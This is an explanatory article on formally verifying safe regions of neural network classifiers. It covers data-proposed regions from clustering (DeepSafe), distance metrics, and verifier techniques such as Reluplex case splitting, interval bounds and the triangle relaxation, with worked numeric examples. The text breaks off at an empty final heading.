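# Finding and verifying safe regions for neural network classifiers

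## What is a safe region, and why prove one instead of testing single inputs?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Testing runs the network on one input at a time and records the output. Much of the field concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories, such as which digit a handwritten image shows or which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another. A safe region is a set of inputs with a definite shape, such as a ball or a box, for which someone has proved that a classifier always gives one stated label. Researchers usually choose the set by hand, as a small ball around a test image. Another approach uses labelled data to propose the regions' locations and sizes, and a program called a verifier then tries to prove that they are safe.

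### Scores, labels and adversarial perturbations

An input to a classifier is a list of numbers. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the list holds 784 brightness values. The network passes these numbers through several layers of arithmetic to compute one score for each possible label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, describe the network as a function from images to vectors of scores, and an image's label is the one with the highest score. If an image scores 7.1 for "3", 6.8 for "8" and less for everything else, its label is "3". The margin of a label is its score minus the highest score of any other label, so here "3" has a margin of 0.3. A positive margin means the network gives the image that label.

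An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a correctly classified input that makes the classifier give a wrong label. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows pictures of cars that a well-trained network labelled as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse after slight alterations, although a person would still recognise them all as cars.

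### Distances, balls and boxes

"Small" needs a measure of distance, and three are common. For an input x and a centre c:

- The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in every variable: |x₁ − c₁| + |x₂ − c₂| + … + |xₙ − cₙ|.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line one, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single variable.

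A ball of radius r is the set of all points at distance r or less from the centre. With two variables, the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L-infinity ball is an upright square with sides of length 2r.

For the same centre and radius, the L1 diamond fits inside the L2 disc, which fits inside the L-infinity square, because the L1 distance is never smaller than the L2 distance, and the L2 distance is never smaller than the L-infinity distance. For example, the point (0.6, 0.6) is at L1 distance 1.2 from the origin, L2 distance about 0.85 and L-infinity distance 0.6, so with a radius of 1 around the origin it lies outside the diamond but inside the disc and the square. (*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on data-proposed regions, prints the inequality between L1 and L2 the wrong way round, but its conclusion that the L1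 ball lies within the L2 ball is right.) The choice of distance matters more as the number of variables grows. In two dimensions the L1 ball fills half of the L-infinity ball with the same radius, but in five dimensions it fills only 1/120.

A box bounds each variable by its own lower and upper limit. An L-infinity ball is a box whose sides all have the same length, but a general box can be long in one direction and thin in another, which makes it easy to fit to data. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. One set of tasks in the contest starts from sentences that a language model has turned into lists of 30 numbers. The task designers reworded each sentence in many ways that kept the meaning and took the smallest box containing all the results.

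### The property to prove

Let S be a region and l the label that the classifier ought to give there. The property is:

for every x in S, and for every label l′ other than l, score(x, l) > score(x, l′).

A region S is safe for label l if the margin of l is positive everywhere in S. This can be checked separately for each wrong label, and a region can pass some checks and fail others. If a verifier proves that a particular wrong label never outscores l in S, then S is a targeted safe region for that label. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a car's camera viewing a traffic light, where mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable but mistaking green for red is not.

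Testing individual points can't cover all of S, because a region contains infinitely many points. Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels makes the number finite, but still far too large to test. If each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit can only stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

Testing only the extremes can also miss failures in between. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car. These networks output an angle instead of a label, but the difficulty is the same. The researchers blended clear camera images with foggy ones at every strength from none to full. One network's steering error was 0.69 times what the car could tolerate at full fog, but 1.01 times at strength 0.41. With low sun, it was 0.37 times at full strength and 1.87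 times at strength 0.60. The network left its lane in simulated drives in both conditions, so an assessor who calculated the error only at full strength would have wrongly passed it.

### Local and global robustness

Most verification work checks local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if every point within a radius ε of x gets the same label as x. This resembles the safe-region property but differs in two ways. First, the tester chooses the radius and normally uses the same one around every input, however crowded or empty that part of the input space is. Second, local robustness only compares the network's labels with each other, so a network that classifies an image of a 3 and everything nearby as an "8" is locally robust there. The safe-region property instead requires every point to get an expected label l, which is specified independently of the network.

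Proving local robustness at one input also does not show that the classifier is robust at the next. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover a space with hundreds of dimensions, that proofs about some neighbourhoods do not carry over to others, and that each proof takes appreciable time.

No useful classifier can be robust everywhere. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines a classifier as globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label. Suppose such a classifier labels input a as "3" and input b as "8". A straight line from a to b can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The label can't change at any step, so b must also be a "3", which is a contradiction. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label meets the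 definition. The requirement itself is at fault, since a person sorting the same images would fail it too. The right answer has to change somewhere between a 3 and an 8, and two nearly identical images will fall on either side of that boundary.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require robustness only for confident inputs. If the label's margin at x is at least a threshold δ, then no permitted perturbation of x may change the label. This excludes inputs near a boundary, which have small margins. Raising δ makes the property easier to satisfy but covers fewer inputs, so they look for the smallest δ for which it holds. Their tool, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper bounds on this δ and tightens them until time runs out. Given three hours, the average gap between its bounds was 1.9, against 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier. For a perturbation that blackens a 3-by-3 square at the centre of a digit,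 VHAGaR found the exact margin above which no image labelled "2" could turn into a "3". Athavale and colleagues also restrict the requirement to confident inputs, but measure confidence by the probability that the network assigns to its label.

This makes a global guarantee possible, but the guarantee excludes inputs below the confidence threshold δ. If the network mislabels an input with a large margin, the property requires nearby inputs to get the same wrong label. The property also covers every possible image, including pure noise, because nobody has a formal description of which images are meaningful. A noise pattern that no camera will ever produce can therefore raise δ for all inputs. Regions drawn from labelled data do not cover every input, but they stay close to inputs that somebody has seen and labelled.

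### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a search for an adversarial perturbation. The standard kind, projected gradient descent, starts from some point in the region and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moving the point back whenever it leaves the region. If the margin reaches zero, the attack has found a counterexample, a point at which the property fails. If it does not, the search may have stopped at a local minimum even though the margin is lower elsewhere in the region.

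*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a region can contain a counterexample even when attacks find none. The team trained 26 networks to give a wrong label at certain planted points and to resist attacks everywhere else, then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could find a counterexample. This left 206 planted counterexamples, all inside small balls where the attacks had found nothing. Because these networks are artificial, they do not show how often ordinary networks contain such points. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of testing the filters that guard language models, arguing that failed attacks show only "the absence of attacks tried".

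### What a verifier returns

A verifier turns the property round and asks whether S contains any point x at which some wrong label scores at least as high as l. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Proof.** No such point exists, and S is a safe region. Verifiers report this as "unsat", because the request for a counterexample cannot be satisfied.
- **Counterexample.** The verifier returns a point at which the property fails ("sat"). Anyone can check it by running the network on that point.
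- **No answer.** The verifier reaches its time limit, or stops and reports "unknown". The region may be safe or not.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the contest awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for no answer, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and without soundness a proof is worth little. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the region, searches around the most promising samples, and reports "unsat" if the outputs it has found leave no room for a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound"; they show only that the search found no counterexample.

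A complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. An incomplete one may finish and return "unknown", usually because it replaces the network's exact behaviour with a cruder estimate that is quicker to compute. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that came ninth of thirteen entrants, runs an attack, then tries one family of such estimates, and stops without an answer if neither succeeds.

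A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. VERAPAK, the verifier described in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), keeps a queue of undecided boxes and works until every part is marked safe or unsafe, or until time runs out. Timeouts do happen in practice. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, one of the strongest complete verifiers failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks involving six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. On the worst of the six, it failed to finish about one task in seven.

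### Proposing a region and then proving it

A verifier must be given a region and a label. Gopinath and colleagues get both from data. Their method uses clustering, an automatic way of sorting points into groups, to group labelled inputs that lie close together and share a label. It then draws a ball around each group. The ball's centre is an average and need not be an actual input, and its radius depends on how tightly the group is packed. Each ball is a candidate region, and the group's shared label is the label to prove. A verifier then checks the candidate against each wrong label in turn.

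They compare this to finding likely invariants in program analysis. An invariant is a condition that holds at some point in a program on every run, for example that a counter is never negative at a certain line. One way to find invariants is to run the program many times, note which conditions held on all of those runs, and then try to prove them for every possible run. The guess can come from anywhere, since the proof does not depend on where it came from. If the guess is wrong, trying to prove it uses some computing time and produces a counterexample.

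The comparison is a good one up to a point. A proved invariant is a fact about the program, and that is all it was meant to be. A safe region is supposed to deliver more, because two separate claims are in play:

1. The network gives the label l at every point of S.
2. The true label, the one the input ought to have, is l at every point of S.

The verifier can prove the claim about the network, but not the claim about true labels, which depend on human judgement or on facts about the world. That second claim rests on the data and on the assumption that points between similar examples deserve the same label. A successful proof doesn't establish this assumption, although Gopinath and colleagues, who state it as their main hypothesis, write that it does. The proof concerns only the network's scores, so a network that is consistently wrong throughout S would also pass.

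Counterexamples have the same ambiguity. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the internal representations that three text classifiers produced for 10,000 toxic prompts. However they drew the boxes, some points inside would be classified as harmless, and they call these points safety holes. But a box also contains corners that toxic prompts may never reach, and they couldn't convert the points back into text to check. A safety hole could therefore mean either that the classifier has a fault, if the true label is "toxic" throughout the box, or that the box is too large.

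## How can labelled data suggest where a classifier ought to be robust?

If nearby inputs usually share a label, it is reasonable to expect the same label throughout a region where tightly grouped examples all have it. For images, the usual region is still a ball around each example, according to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025). DeepSafe, which Gopinath and colleagues released in 2017 and published in 2018, uses groups of examples instead. It finds them by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, until every group contains only one label.

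### k-means clustering

k-means sorts points into k groups, called clusters, where k is a number chosen in advance. Each cluster has a centroid, which is the average of its points, variable by variable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick k starting centroids at random, for example k of the data points.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the points now assigned to it.
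4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

No round can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centroids, so the algorithm eventually converges. The final grouping may not be the best one, and another random start may lead to a different result.

For example, a dataset might contain six points with two variables each. Four are circles, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 3) and (9.5, 4), and two are stars, at (9, 1) and (10, 1). If k is 2 and the starting centroids are (0, 0) and (1, 3), then (2, 0) is nearer to the first centroid, while (9.5, 4) and both stars are nearer to the second. The centroids move to (1, 0) and (7.375, 2.25). Now (1, 3) is at distance 3 from the first centroid and about 6.4 from the second, so it joins the first cluster. The centroids move to (1, 1) and (9.5, 2) and stay there. One cluster holds three circles, and the other holds a circle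 and both stars.

### Splitting until every cluster has one label

Ordinary k-means ignores labels, which is why it put a circle with the stars. Gopinath and colleagues use the labels to choose k and to decide when to stop:

1. Set k to the number of different labels in the data, and run k-means.
2. Keep every cluster whose points all have the same label.
3. Run k-means again inside each mixed cluster, with k set to the number of labels found there.
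4. Repeat until every cluster has a single label.

In the example, the first pass leaves one cluster with two labels. The second pass runs k-means with k = 2 on that cluster's three points and separates the circle at (9.5, 4) from the two stars. All three clusters now have one label each, so the procedure stops. The circles are now in two clusters. In general, a label gets as many clusters as it takes to separate it from the others, and the ten digits in MNIST needed thousands of clusters.

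Every split produces smaller clusters, so the procedure has to end unless two identical inputs have different labels, because clustering by distance can't separate them. This happens in real datasets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found an image that appears with more than one label in SVHN, a standard collection of photographed house numbers. Such inputs have to be removed before the procedure starts.

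The clustering uses every labelled input, including those set aside for testing. This bases the regions on as much data as possible, but leaves none to check whether the regions contain new inputs.

### From a cluster to a candidate region

For each cluster, DeepSafe computes the centroid c and two distances. R is the largest distance from the centroid to any point in the cluster, and r is the mean distance. A ball of radius R would contain the whole cluster, but its outer parts may lie where examples are sparse and another label begins. Gopinath and colleagues therefore shrink the radius to r. If the points in the cluster have label l, their hypothesis is:

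for every input x, if the distance from x to c is at most r, then the true label of x is l.

No proof about the network can establish this assumption about true labels. The method gives a cluster of n points a density score of n/r and disregards clusters with low scores, because the assumption seems most reasonable where points are dense.

The three circles in the first cluster are at distances √2, √2 and 2 from their centroid. R is therefore 2, r is (1.414 + 1.414 + 2)/3, or about 1.61, and the density is 3/1.61, or about 1.86.

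| Cluster | Centroid | R | r | Density n/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles at (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.61 | 1.86 |
| Stars at (9, 1), (10, 1) | (9.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Circle at (9.5, 4) | (9.5, 4) | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The lone circle is its own centroid. Its ball has radius zero and contains only that point, so it yields no region.

Shrinking the radius also leaves some examples outside their own region. Unless all the points in a cluster are equally far from the centroid, at least one is further away than the mean distance. Here the circle at (1, 3) is at distance 2 and falls outside the disc of radius 1.61. A box drawn from the lowest to the highest value of each variable would contain all three circles, but the box for the two stars would have no height because they share their second coordinate.

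### What the density score favours

The score n/r is the number of points per unit of distance, not per unit of area or volume. For a given number of points, it is highest for the smallest region. The cluster of two stars scores 4 and the cluster of three circles scores 1.86, although the stars' disc has about a tenth of the area. The circle cluster would need seven points at the same mean distance to score higher than the stars.

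The problem is clearest in clusters of two points, where the mean distance is half the gap between them. The score is then 4 divided by the gap, so it grows without limit as the points get closer. Two nearly identical examples can therefore top the ranking even though their region covers little more than a single test input.

This affects which regions get checked, because Gopinath and colleagues ran their verifier only on the densest clusters. The number of regions proved safe is therefore a poor measure of how much of the input space they cover, unless the radii are also reported.

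### Examples left without a region

Single-point clusters leave some of the data uncovered. On MNIST, about one training image in twenty ended up alone in a cluster. Leaving such inputs out of a safety check is risky. The lone circle in the example, for instance, sits near the stars, where a classifier could easily misclassify it.

Gopinath and colleagues suggest two reasons why a dataset might produce many tiny clusters. If the examples there are sparse, that part of the input space has too little training data, and collecting more would help. If they are crowded, noise or irrelevant variables may be causing the algorithm to keep splitting. In that case they recommend clustering on fewer, more relevant variables.

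Granular-ball computing, a separate field, builds almost the same balls to summarise a dataset so that simple classifiers run faster. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient and Adaptive Granular-ball Generation Method in Classification Problem*, start with one ball around all the data and split it by the number of labels until each ball is pure enough. The radius is again the mean distance, with the maximum as an option. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GBG++*, regard most single-point balls as outliers and add a step to detect them. That makes sense for resisting labelling errors but is riskier for safety, because an isolated example may be a correct record of something rare.

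Work by Yang and colleagues suggests another way to choose a radius, which does cover isolated points. They measured the smallest distance between any two examples with different labels. If every example gets a ball with a radius just under half that distance, balls with different labels cannot overlap. In the worked example, the closest circle and star are about 3.04 apart, so all six points, including the lone circle, would get a radius of about 1.52. In MNIST, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different digits is 0.737. That would allow a radius of nearly 0.37, while robustness experiments typically use 0.1.

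Yang and colleagues made these measurements to argue that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust, not to generate regions. One weakness of using the rule to generate regions is that the closest pair in the dataset sets the radius for every example. In SVHN, the duplicated image reduces the separation to zero, and removing three of the 73,257 examples raises it to 0.094. A gap between labelled examples also doesn't show what the labels inside it should be.

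A third option is to use cells instead of balls. k-means already divides the input space into one cell per centroid, containing all the points nearer to that centroid than to any other, but DeepSafe keeps only a ball around each centroid. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) used similar cells, one around each training example, to train more robust networks. They model real data as lying on thin sheets within a space of many more dimensions, and they prove that balls around the examples can cover only a vanishing share of the neighbourhood that a robust classifier has to get right. Cells leave no gaps, but they also extend far from any example, where there is least reason to expect the cluster's label.

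### A cluster with one label can have a ball with two

DeepSafe stops splitting a cluster when all its points share a label, but the cluster's ball can still contain labelled points from another class. Suppose the circles are at (0, 4) and (0, −4) and the stars are at (3.5, 0) and (8.5, 0). k-means can converge with the circles in one cluster, centred on (0, 0), and the stars in another, centred on (6, 0). Each cluster then has only one label, so the splitting stops. But the circles' ball has radius 4, so it contains the star at (3.5, 0).

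The hypothesis is false for this ball, and we can tell without a verifier. Gopinath and colleagues recognise that clusters with different labels can overlap, which makes the right label in the overlap uncertain. They note that shrinking the radius can remove such overlaps, but it doesn't help here because both circles are equally far from the centroid and r equals R.

One remedy that takes little computation is to check every labelled point inside a ball before accepting it. Xie and colleagues do something similar by defining a ball's contents as all the examples within its radius, whichever group they came from. Their method also avoids the random starts of k-means, which they criticise for giving different balls on different runs. It repeatedly finds the most common label among the examples not yet covered, centres a ball on the average of the uncovered examples with that label, and removes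 whatever falls inside.

### Choosing a distance

The candidate regions depend on how distance is measured, including the units of each coordinate. If the second coordinate in the worked example is expressed in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times larger. The lone circle is then at (9.5, 40), and its nearest neighbour is the circle at (1, 30) instead of a star. The best first split now puts these two circles together, and they get a region of their own.

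The choice between L1 and L2 is less clear-cut. Gopinath and colleagues used L2 for an aircraft controller with 5 input variables and L1 for MNIST, which has 784. They based this on work by Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, about an effect called concentration. As the number of variables grows, the nearest and farthest points from any given point tend to become almost equally far away, so "near" means less and less. One measure of this is the relative contrast:

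(farthest distance − nearest distance) / nearest distance.

Aggarwal and colleagues show that, for two points drawn uniformly at random with d variables, the expected contrast approaches a constant times √(1/(2k + 1)) / √d, where k is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2. Contrast therefore falls at the same rate for both as d grows. By this formula, going from 5 variables to 784 divides the contrast by about 12.5, while switching from L2 to L1 increases it by only about 29%.

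More contrast doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse*, confirmed that L1 has higher contrast than L2. But when they classified the inputs in 37 two-label problems by their eleven nearest neighbours, they found no statistically significant difference between the two. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, proved that for a broad class of data, all distances in this family concentrate exponentially fast as variables are added. The result has exceptions, and its proof assumes that the variables are independent. Neighbouring pixels in an image are not independent, so distances between images may concentrate less than the theory suggests. Even so, the case that L1 produces better clusters of images is weak.

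Concentration also makes the shrinking step less effective. If all the points in a cluster are about equally far from the centroid, the mean distance is close to the maximum, so replacing R with r changes little. The examples then lie near the surface of the ball, with few or none in the middle.

A more practical reason to prefer L1 was that the verifier could handle L1 balls but not L2 balls. After clustering with L2, the researchers therefore checked the L1 ball with the same centre and radius. This ball is smaller and may contain none of the data. In the worked example, all three circles are at L1 distance 2 from their centroid, so the L1 ball of radius 1.61 contains none of them.

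### Why the method does not need the network's weights

The clustering uses only inputs and labels. The verifier, which runs later, needs the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the arrangement of its layers. The same candidate regions can therefore be used for several networks, or for one network before and after retraining, which makes the results comparable.

Other methods get their regions from inside the network. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) studied networks in which each hidden neuron is either "on", with a positive output, or "off", with an output of zero. They looked for patterns of on and off neurons that guarantee a particular label. In their small example, the first neuron is on when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and the second is off when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Every input that meets both conditions gets label 1. These inputs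 form an unbounded wedge, which no ball around a group of examples could match.

Geng, Le and colleagues also favour activation patterns in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022). They argue that regions built around data are too tight to include the test inputs, and report patterns that cover 84% of the MNIST data while still allowing verification.

A region defined by a network's own activity reflects the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the network treats some 3s exactly as it treats 8s, an activation pattern may group them together. Clusters of labelled data separate the 3s from the 8s regardless of how the network treats them, so they can show where it ought to behave differently.

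### When the network supplies the labels

This advantage is lost if the labels come from the network. Gopinath and colleagues say their method also works without training data, because a user can generate random inputs, label them by running the trained network, and cluster the results. The clustering still doesn't need the network's weights, but the expected label in each region is the one the network gave to the sampled points. A proof would show that the network gives the same label throughout the region, much as a proof of local robustness does.

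In the worked example, suppose a network wrongly labels everything near (9.5, 4) as a star. It will label random inputs from that area as stars, and these can form one large, pure cluster around the true stars and the misclassified circle. The verifier may then prove that the network labels the whole region as a star without revealing the mistake. With the original labels, the circle would have forced the cluster to split. Counterexamples also become harder to interpret, because they show that the network gives nearby points different labels, but not which label is wrong or whether a genuine boundary runs between them.

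For this reason, the researchers tell the user to check that the labels are valid. How feasible this is depends on the inputs. A random input to the aircraft controller describes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, so an expert can at least consider which way to turn. A random 784-pixel image is almost always noise and has no true label. The density score also changes meaning, since it now reflects how the user drew the samples rather than where real inputs are common.

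## How does a verifier prove that a candidate region is safe?

DeepSafe passes each candidate region to a verifier as a centre, a radius and an expected label. The verifier treats the network's weights as a system of equations and works out which scores those equations allow.

### One query for each wrong label

For a region with centre c, radius r and expected label l, Gopinath and colleagues put the negated property to the verifier as a separate question about each wrong label l′:

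is there an x such that distance(x, c) ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)?

If no such x exists, the region is a targeted safe region for l′. If no such x exists for any wrong label, the region is safe. A digit classifier needs nine queries per region. The aircraft controller chooses between five pieces of advice, so it needs four. (It gives the best advice the lowest score, so there the comparison of scores is reversed.)

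Gopinath and colleagues try the wrong labels in order of their scores at the centroid, highest first. Suppose the centroid of a cluster of 3s scores 9 for "3", 7 for "8" and −2 for "1". The query for "8" comes before the query for "1" because the score for "8" is closer to the score for "3", so "8" is more likely to overtake "3" somewhere in the region. Their verifier, Reluplex, usually finds a solution faster than it proves that none exists, so this order tends to expose an unsafe region early. It saves no time on a safe region, where the verifier has to run every query. But the queries don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

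The query for l′ can return an input that the network does not label l′. Suppose the query for "8" returns an image that scores 5.0 for "3", 5.2 for "8" and 6.1 for "9". The network labels this image "9". The image is still a counterexample to the region's safety, because "3" does not have the highest score. A region can therefore fail the targeted check for "8" even if the network never outputs "8" there. A user who cares only about 3s being mistaken for 8s could add the condition that "8" must also outscore every other label. Fewer inputs would satisfy this stricter query, so more regions would pass.

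### Stable and unstable neurons

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can efficiently find the lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints. The weighted sums in a network are linear, but the ReLUs are not, which makes verification difficult. A ReLU leaves a positive weighted sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero but has a bend at zero. Once the sign of every neuron's weighted sum is fixed, the whole network is therefore a single linear function of its input.

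A neuron is stable in a region if its weighted sum is known to keep one sign there, and unstable otherwise. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives an example network with one input x and two hidden neurons, whose weighted sums are x − 1 and 2x + 1. The margin of the expected label is 1 − 3 × ReLU(x − 1). If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − 1 is never positive, so that neuron is stable and the margin is always 1. If the region extends to x = 2, the neuron becomes unstable and the margin falls to −2 there.

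The neuron with the sum 2x + 1 is unstable in both regions, but it doesn't affect the margin because it adds the same amount to both scores. It therefore helps to calculate the margin directly rather than each score separately. When x is between −1 and 1, the expected label scores between 2 and 5 and the other label between 1 and 4. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which label wins, even though the expected label is always ahead by exactly 1.

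Smaller regions tend to have fewer unstable neurons. This is one reason why Gopinath and colleagues expected small clusters to make verification more manageable.

### Checking every combination of signs

A slightly larger example shows how the main methods work. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons with weighted sums p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂. The margin of the expected label is:

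margin = 1 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)

The candidate region is a box of half-width e around (0, 0), so both inputs lie between −e and e. The margin is 1 at the centre. The task is to find how large e can be before the margin reaches zero somewhere in the box.

Both p and q range from −2e to 2e, so both neurons are unstable and there are four combinations of signs. In each one the margin is linear:

| Signs | Margin | Lowest value | Where it occurs |
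|---|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 | 1 − p − q = 1 − 2x₁ | 1 − 2e | x₁ = e |
| p ≥ 0, q ≤ 0 | 1 − p = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 − 2e | (e, e) |
| p ≤ 0, q ≥ 0 | 1 − q = 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 1 − 2e | (e, −e) |
| p ≤ 0, q ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 | everywhere |

These cases cover the whole box, so the lowest margin is exactly 1 − 2e. The box is safe if e is below 0.5. At e = 0.5, the point (0.5, 0) has a margin of zero, which counts as a counterexample.

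This method, called case splitting, always gives the exact answer, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft networks have 300 hidden neurons each, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that even simple verification problems of this kind are NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, a verifier can often avoid most of the cases.

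### Reluplex splits only when it has to

Reluplex, the verifier that DeepSafe used, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It represents each hidden neuron by one variable for its weighted input sum and another for its output. At first it doesn't require the output to equal the ReLU of the sum, which leaves only linear constraints that simplex can handle. Reluplex then finds neurons that violate the ReLU requirement and corrects them one at a time, adjusting other variables whenever a correction violates one of the linear equations.

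Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x between 0 and 1. Its hidden neurons have weighted sums x and −x, and the network adds their outputs. The verifier searches for an input that gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The hidden outputs must now add up to 0.5, so Reluplex sets the output of the neuron with sum x to 0.5.
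3. That neuron's weighted sum is still 0, which doesn't match its output. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. The sum equals the input, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The other neuron's sum becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, which is correct.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 satisfies the query, and Reluplex found it without splitting the problem into cases. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It then solves the problem once with that neuron's sum at zero or above and once with it at zero or below.

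Reluplex also keeps updating the lower and upper limits of its variables. After a split, these limits often become tight enough to show that other neurons are stable. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. Gopinath and colleagues helped this process by giving Reluplex the range of each input variable within the cluster. If the limits contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

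Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two aircraft networks. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three almost instantly and ran out of time on the other five after four hours. According to its logs, it was fast on the queries where it could avoid case splitting and timed out on the rest. Because all eight queries had solutions, this comparison doesn't show how well the solvers prove that a region is safe. Proofs can take much longer. For one property, Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of total computation to prove it for 41 aircraft networks, and it timed out on four more.

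### Interval bounds

A verifier can also avoid working through cases by calculating a lower bound on the margin, a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in the region. If the bound is positive, the region is safe. If it is not, the region may still be safe, because the bound may be too low. Maleki and Adibi (2026) point out in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that a loose bound can fail to certify a robust input but can't certify one that is not robust.

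The simplest way to get a bound is to pass ranges through the network instead of numbers. In the two-neuron example:

- p and q each lie between −2e and 2e.
- ReLU(p) and ReLU(q) therefore each lie between 0 and 2e.
- The margin is at least 1 − 2e − 2e = 1 − 4e.

This bound is positive only if e is below 0.25, which is half the true limit. The calculation underestimates the limit because it combines two worst cases that can't happen together. The sum p reaches 2e only at (e, e), while q reaches 2e only at (e, −e).

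Wang, Pei and colleagues call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − x also lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats 2x and x as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 2. Their verifier, ReluVal, reduces the problem by carrying formulas through the network for as long as it can. In their example, a small network calculates a steering angle as (2x + 3y) − (x + y), where x is between 4 and 6 and y is between 1 and 5. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 22. Simplifying the formula to x + 2y gives a range from 6 to 16, which proves that the angle stays below 20.

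This method is exact here because both hidden neurons are stable. If a neuron is unstable, no single linear formula gives its exact output, so ReluVal has to use numerical limits instead.

### The triangle relaxation

A better approach is to enclose the bent graph of an unstable ReLU between straight lines. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a linear approximation of this kind, now often called the triangle relaxation. If the weighted sum z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the output must satisfy three conditions:

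- output ≥ 0
- output ≥ z
- output ≤ U(z − L) / (U − L)

On a graph of output against z, these lines form a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The verifier allows any point in the triangle, so it covers every output the neuron can produce, along with some that it can't.

In the two-neuron example, L is −2e and U is 2e for both neurons. The upper line is:

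2e(z + 2e) / 4e = z/2 + e

Applying this to both neurons gives:

ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) ≤ (p/2 + e) + (q/2 + e) = (p + q)/2 + 2e = x₁ + 2e

The last step uses p + q = 2x₁. Since x₁ is at most e, the two outputs add up to at most 3e. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 3e, which is positive if e is below 1/3.

This bound is tighter than the interval bound because it preserves how p and q depend on the inputs, so x₂ cancels. It is still not exact, because at the point (e, 0) each neuron outputs e, but the triangle allows values up to 1.5e.

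| Method | Lower bound | Proof succeeds for | Bound at e = 0.2 | Bound at e = 0.3 | Bound at e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4e | e < 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Triangles | 1 − 3e | e < 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Four sign cases | 1 − 2e | e < 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The network is the same in every row. At e = 0.4 the region is safe, but neither intervals nor triangles can prove it.

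### Faster and tighter bounds

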